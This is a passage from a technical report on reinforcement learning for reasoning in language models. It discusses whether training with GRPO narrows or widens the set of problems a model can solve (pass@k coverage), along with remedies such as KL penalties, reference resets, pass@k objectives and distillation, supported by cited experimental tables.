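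| Model | No examples: before | No examples: after | 100 examples: before | 100 examples: after | 300 examples: before | 300 examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 75.1 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 47.6 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 86.8 |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations, but they didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Gemma-3-1B improved, even though before GRPO it also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 samples each. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples each, and those rare successes were enough to start learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore still work when a model initially scores zero on a test set.

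In another version, the models never practised the second operation by itself. After 300 combined examples, pass@1 was 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 17 to 40 per cent. The models still failed almost every test of the second operation alone, even though they used it in complete solutions. Qu therefore doesn't claim that testing the separate skills improves predictions beyond what pass@k already provides.

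Supervised examples can also do harm. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Averaging a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update at every step avoided this loss. It also gave the highest pass@32 of the methods that used one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either kind of training alone. Higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning doesn't always lead to a better final model, as the TailSFT experiments showed. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues (2025) with the same result.

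**Mid-training** continues next-token training on selected text before the final stages. Bansal and colleagues tested a related change, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text throughout pre-training. On competition mathematics, this increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger, which raised the starting accuracy but not the gain. The added text changed both the amount and the content of the training data, so the comparison doesn't show that content alone made the difference. Qu also reports that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning and trained it further on text rich in checking and backtracking. The model then improved much as a model that was a better starting point without this extra training did.

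**Hints or partial solutions** leave the model less of the solution to find. If the model has a 0.03 probability of producing each half of a solution, it has a 0.0009 probability of producing the whole, and under 1 per cent of groups of 8 are mixed. Supplying the first half raises that share to 22 per cent. The model then learns only how to finish, so the hints have to shrink as training proceeds. Most of the evidence is about diagnosis, such as the partial-solution test by Bachmann and colleagues. Qu proposed measuring, before training, how often the model can finish a solution from each step, but did not train models with hints.

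**Curricula** order problems by difficulty for the current model, so that early groups are mixed and what the model learns can raise p on harder problems. Gemma's six solved prompts make this plausible, although Qu didn't order the prompts by difficulty. Hu and colleagues found that for single problems with p between 0.1 and 0.8, the exact difficulty made little difference, so a curriculum may help mainly by avoiding problems the model almost never solves. Qu cites two related approaches. *DeReason* (2026) divides problems between supervised and reinforcement learning by difficulty, and the ReLIFT method adds supervised solutions for questions the model still can't solve.

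**Denser rewards** can produce a signal even when every response fails, because they give more credit to failures that are closer to a solution. Clay and colleagues scored each attempt at the film quotation by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B then reached nearly 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the right-or-wrong reward. But the copy with raised p did worse than before, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the exact quotation.

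They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem and used another language model to give credit for five intermediate results. The table gives the percentage of 128 responses that were correct.

| Reward | Raised p | Unmodified | Suppressed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.92 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0 |
| With partial credit | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0 |

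Partial credit made a large difference to the unmodified model. Under the right-or-wrong reward, this model stalled near 10 per cent. Qwen2-7B reached 99.9 per cent on the quotation task from a slightly lower initial p, so the initial p doesn't determine the result by itself.

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours with almost no support in the base model. But their two successes started from 0.5 and 3.9 per cent, so they are better evidence that dense rewards help with rare behaviours than with absent ones. The suppressed model earned more and more partial credit on the AIME problem but never gave the right answer. It may be a harder case than a model that simply doesn't know the answer, since its training had specifically discouraged the correct response. The credit scheme was also designed around the solution to that one problem, and developers can't design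 such schemes by hand for thousands of problems.

**Exploration bonuses** have the least direct support here, since the case for XPO is theoretical. A bonus can reduce the number of rewards an algorithm needs, but the lower bound of Foster and colleagues implies that it can't remove the need to sample a hidden response in the worst case. Bonuses are therefore most promising where rewards take a lot of work to obtain, for example when experts have to read each proof. They help much less when a unit test can check each response with almost no effort, because most of the work is still generating enough responses.

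## Does reinforcement learning narrow or widen coverage?

Once reinforcement learning gets started, it nearly always raises a model's average accuracy. Its effect on rare correct responses is harder to predict, and researchers disagree about it. After training, a model can be more accurate on a single attempt yet solve fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

### What happens to two equally good responses

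Suppose a checker accepts b, c and d in the four-response example and rejects a. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Responses b and d both have reward 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and

π*(b)/π*(d) = π_ref(b)/π_ref(d) = 0.09/0.001 = 90

This ratio stays at 90 to 1 however weak the penalty is. Response d still becomes more common, because as a becomes less likely, the probabilities of b and d grow by the same factor.

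Without the penalty, the result depends on the path that training takes. A softmax policy has a score for each response and gives it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If every response has its own score, an exact policy gradient changes the score of y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − J)

where J is the current average reward. The factor π(y) appears because the gradient averages over the model's own samples. At the start, b's score therefore rises 90 times as fast as d's, and the ratio between them keeps growing until no wrong responses are left.

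The table compares two policies that are both right 99 per cent of the time. The last column shows the coverage coefficient C for the example's original target, which assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to b, c and d.

| Policy | a | b | c | d | Ratio of b to d | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 90 | 30.6 |
| Ideal policy with β ≈ 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.089 | 0.0099 | 90 | 3.1 |
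| Policy gradient without a penalty | 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 | 2,600 | 70 |

Without the penalty, d ends up rarer than it was in the base model, although the checker accepts it every time.

Pass@k for this prompt doesn't reflect the loss, because b is also correct. It falls only if the chance of any correct response falls, which can happen when training on some problems changes what the model does on others. Suppose a model uses approach A for 90 per cent of its responses and approach B for 10 per cent, whatever the problem. A solves 80 per cent of problems, B solves the other 20 per cent, and the model can't predict which approach a problem needs. Its accuracy is 74 per cent and its pass@100 is almost 100 per cent. Training for accuracy makes it use A every time, which raises accuracy to 80 per cent but lowers pass@100 to 80 per cent. A KL penalty may not prevent this. A's average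 reward is 0.6 higher than B's, so with β = 0.1 the optimal policy uses B only once in about 3,600 responses.

### Evidence for narrowing

In the best-known study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, drawing 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models scored higher once the number of samples reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 samples.

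They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Omni-MATH, new problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
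| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised accuracy on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose by a further 16 points over the same 300 steps. Each step used 128 problems, and by the end the model had trained on each one about 29 times. Most of the narrowing therefore happened while the model was learning little that carried over to new problems. This is good evidence that long training on a small set narrows coverage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does so in general.

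A comparison of models trained with six algorithms, including the GRPO model from step 150, supports this reading. Their pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, compared with 69.1 for the base model. Three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model on these problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a range of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not. These counts are small, so chance could explain part of the difference, as in the earlier comparison of AIME results.

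Yue and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the base models' lead. The first was that the base models were guessing answers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The second explanation was that the trained models trailed only because their samples were less varied. Raising their temperature until their outputs were as random as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

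They also claim that all the reasoning of trained models already exists in the base model. Part of the evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The base model gave low perplexity to a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, so those solutions looked typical of its output. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. A step that the base model takes only once in a million attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by just 1.4 per cent.

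Across the models and benchmarks that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Invisible Leash*, more problems lost a verified success after training than gained one. Some trained models also became more uncertain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied, so randomness in a model's tokens is a poor measure of coverage. Consistent with the narrowing account, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite a finding that reinforcement learning does no better than sampling from a version of the base model sharpened to make likely responses even likelier.

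### Evidence for widening

The clearest gains come from tasks that the base model has hardly learned. In Qu's string experiments from the previous section, GRPO made Gemma-3-1B's very rare successes more frequent and extended them to new problems, which raised both pass@1 and pass@64.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests when reinforcement learning widens coverage, in a setting that controls the data in each training stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. On tasks that the base model already solved, pass@k was already near its ceiling, so training could add little. The paper uses this to explain why earlier studies disagree. Studies that find no gain mostly use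 standard mathematics and programming problems, which pre-training covers well, while several studies that find large gains use synthetic tasks.

Length of training may also matter. ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trains for much longer than usual, which expands reasoning boundaries according to its paper's title. In the Omni-MATH experiment, by contrast, pass@256 kept falling as training went on. But the number of steps is not the only difference between the two. ProRL uses a KL penalty and resets its reference policy from time to time, while the Omni-MATH runs had no KL penalty and repeated 2,000 problems.

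Some apparent evidence for widening comes from tests that use too small a k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over their base models up to k = 16. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lead shrank as k grew. The curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments often crossed only when k reached the tens or hundreds, so a lead at k = 16 doesn't establish whether training widened coverage. The lead is still useful to a developer who can draw only 16 samples.

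The scoring method can also change the comparison. A base model that guesses gains more from extra attempts than a trained model that already succeeds on most problems, so counting only sound reasoning should favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K to count answers this way, and argue that training on right-or-wrong rewards does encourage correct reasoning. However, the judges that score the reasoning miss planted errors, as an earlier section described. Lucky guesses also can't easily explain why base models also caught up on programming problems with unit tests. The hand-checked AIME problems suggest too that the gains aren't just lucky guesses, although only six were checked per model.

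### When a length limit holds the base model back

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) found that reinforcement learning narrowed coverage in a small Qwen3 model but not in a larger one. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, they trained the models on about 14,100 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens per response. The table gives their results on 120 problems from AIME and HMMT, another American mathematics competition.

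| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 0.080 | 0.256 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 0.104 | 0.271 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.144 | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.229 | 0.452 | 0.642 |

At 4 billion parameters, the token limit cut off 21.6 per cent of the base model's responses but only 1.2 per cent of the trained model's. Training had taught the model to finish within the limit, so some of its gain in coverage came from completing solutions that the base model might have completed with more tokens. That gain may have hidden a loss of coverage elsewhere.

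Both changes in pass@256 are also small. The fall at 1.7 billion parameters amounts to three or four problems, and the rise at 4 billion parameters amounts to one problem. Each result comes from a single checkpoint. The experiment shows how a length limit can affect the comparison, but it is too small to show that larger models avoid narrowing.

### How training can lose a good response on the way

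In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can lose coverage even while its average reward rises at every step. They call this coverage collapse. They measure it with response coverage, defined earlier in this report as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the chance of a best response.

Suppose the best response to a prompt has reward 1 and a base probability of 0.2, so response coverage is 5. A good response has reward 0.95 and probability 0.6, and a huge number of worthless responses share the remaining 0.2. By the rule above, the good response's score initially rises at a rate of 0.108 and the best response's at 0.046. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the good response's probability rises while all the others fall, including the best response's.

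If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, the probability of the best response falls from 20 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and response coverage worsens from 5 to about 1,000. The probability then recovers slowly, because the response's score changes in proportion to its probability. If the good response were worth 0.99, the best response's probability would fall to about 10⁻²⁵ before recovering, and in practice training would never find that response again.

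The theorem covers REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind GRPO. For any error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem where the base response coverage is at most 6 but the learner's grows exponentially in 1/√ε. For a given learning rate, reaching and keeping an error of ε then takes at least that many steps, up to constants. Best-of-N would find the best response in a few draws. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for every response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the collapse.

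A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help. To let the policy get within ε of the best reward, the penalty's strength β must be no more than about ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare. The ideal policy still has good coverage, but training may take exponentially long to reach it. Yue and colleagues found something compatible with this when they added a KL penalty of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. That result covers a single setting on one model, so it doesn't test the theorem.

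The theorem also doesn't directly explain falling pass@k on mathematics problems. With a single prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward equals p, the probability of a correct response, so it can't rise while p falls. The collapse requires rewards with more than two values. The closest parallel in mathematics is between whole approaches. An approach that works on 80 per cent of problems resembles the good response, and a rare habit of first working out which approach suits the problem resembles the best one. The theory doesn't settle whether language models lose coverage in this way, which is an empirical question.

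### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues show that a strong KL penalty can preserve coverage if its reference moves with the model. Their scheme repeats three steps:

1. Make the current model the reference for the KL penalty.
2. Train the model under a strong penalty, so that it stays close to this reference.
3. Use the resulting model as the next reference.

If every round reaches its ideal policy exactly, the model after t rounds is proportional to

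π_ref(y) × exp(t × r(y)/β)

where π_ref is still the original base model. The reward accumulates over the rounds, but each round only has to solve an easy problem. The ratio of b to d stays at 90 to 1 throughout.

Kim and colleagues warned about the same accumulation in on-policy preference training. Accumulating the reward pushes the model towards overrated responses when the reward model is imperfect, but towards correct ones when a reliable checker provides the reward.

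Real training only approximates each round, and the theorem allows very little error. With a response coverage of 10, β = 1 and a permitted final error of 0.05, it requires 60 rounds, each within about 10⁻⁷ nats of its ideal policy. It then guarantees that, on at least 78 per cent of prompts, the model's probability of giving a best response never falls below half the base model's. A simplified version of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, meets these requirements for policies in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. The number of steps it needs is proportional to the base model's response coverage and to 1/ε³, apart from other factors, so the growth is polynomial instead of exponential.

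The Kimi language models' training loss compares the new policy with the most recent one, so it already includes resets. Online DPO looks similar but usually keeps the original reference, so under this analysis it can still collapse in the same way. In the proofs, GRPO-style clipping reduces the number of samples needed, but nobody has shown that it preserves coverage by itself.

The only experiment is a simulation with exact gradients on a problem adapted from the theorem. REINFORCE plateaued for a long time while the best response was rare. The version with a reset every 100 steps kept improving its coverage and converged sooner. The theory treats each response as a single unit and has not yet been tested on language models. It also guarantees only that coverage is preserved, not that it widens. ProRL's use of resets is encouraging, but its training was so long that the effect of the resets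 alone is hard to judge.

### Other remedies

The remedies aim at different kinds of loss, as their effects on b and d show. The table assumes that the checker accepts both.

| Remedy | Effect on the ratio of b to d | Evidence about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with a fixed reference | Stays at 90 at the optimum, but may grow during training | Lower pass@128 in the one test above |
| Reference resets | Stays at 90 if each round is exact | Proofs and a simulation |
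| Pass@k objective | Grows, but training slows once most responses are correct | Gains in supervised fine-tuning with a similar loss |
| Entropy bonus | Moves towards 1 | Can add variety in wording without new solutions |
| Varied instructions | Depends on the instructions | Better at 1.7 billion parameters, worse at 4 billion |
| Distillation | Moves towards the teacher's ratio | Higher pass@k at every k tested |

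A **pass@k objective** rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. *Pass@k Training* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is one such method. The objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 8, this factor is almost 8 when p is 0.001 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. This weighting helps preserve coverage across problems, but it doesn't preserve particular responses to a problem. For a single prompt with exact gradients, b still pulls ahead of d along the same path as before, but more slowly once p is high.

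In the example with two approaches, the best policy for pass@8 uses A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. Its pass@8 is 99.7 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the base model and 80 per cent for a model trained for accuracy. But its accuracy on one attempt is 53 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the base model and 80 per cent for the model trained for accuracy. *Compute Aligned Training* reported the same trade-off in its fine-tuning results, but it was much smaller.

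Training for best-of-N is the same as training for coverage when a perfect checker selects the response, because best-of-N then succeeds whenever any of the N responses is correct. With an imperfect reward model, the objective should be the true quality of the selected response. Otherwise, extra variety could produce more responses that the reward model overrates, like d in the section on reward hacking. A developer who returns a single response without selection has no reason to accept the loss of accuracy, except to keep coverage for later training.

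**Diversity and exploration bonuses** reward variety directly. An entropy bonus, which favours spread-out distributions, would make b and d equally likely at the optimum because their rewards are equal. But it would also spread probability over worthless responses. If there were 10³⁰ of them, they would take more than half of the probability unless the bonus's strength were below about 0.015 on the scale of the reward. A bonus only for rare correct responses avoids this problem, but d's advantage would have to be 90 times b's to keep their ratio constant, and training can only award the bonus when d appears in a sample. Dilkes and colleagues make the related objection that bonuses based on tokens or whole sequences can reward different wordings of the same idea.

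They propose **varied instructions** instead. During training, the model answers each problem eight times, five times with a suggestion added to the prompt, such as looking for a symmetry, and three times with the plain prompt. It also learns to imitate the correct responses without seeing the suggestions. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five benchmarks from 24.4 to 25.6 per cent, averaged over five runs. Its pass@256 with plain prompts was 0.475, slightly below the 0.483 from ordinary training, but adding the instructions at test time raised it to 0.508, close to the base model's 0.512. The method therefore preserved more solutions that the model could reach when its prompt was changed, but did not widen its coverage with the plain prompt.

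At 4 billion parameters, the instructions lowered the base model's pass@256 from 0.633 to 0.558. Training with them also gave lower average accuracy than ordinary training, though the three runs varied too much to establish a difference. Dilkes and colleagues suggest comparing the base model's pass@k with and without the instructions before training, which takes little compute. Imitating only correct responses was also important. In a single run, the version that imitated every response scored 12.9 per cent below ordinary training.

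Drawing more responses per problem is a simpler way to explore. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained model. They had to stop that run after 220 steps, before its accuracy had levelled off, so shorter training may explain part of the improvement.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave the clearest widening in these experiments. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. The added coverage comes from the teacher, so a developer needs a teacher that already finds the missing solutions. Distillation also doesn't protect against later losses of coverage. DeepCoder-14B was trained with reinforcement learning from a distilled model, and on programming problems its lead over that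 model at small k disappeared as k grew, as it did for the other trained models.
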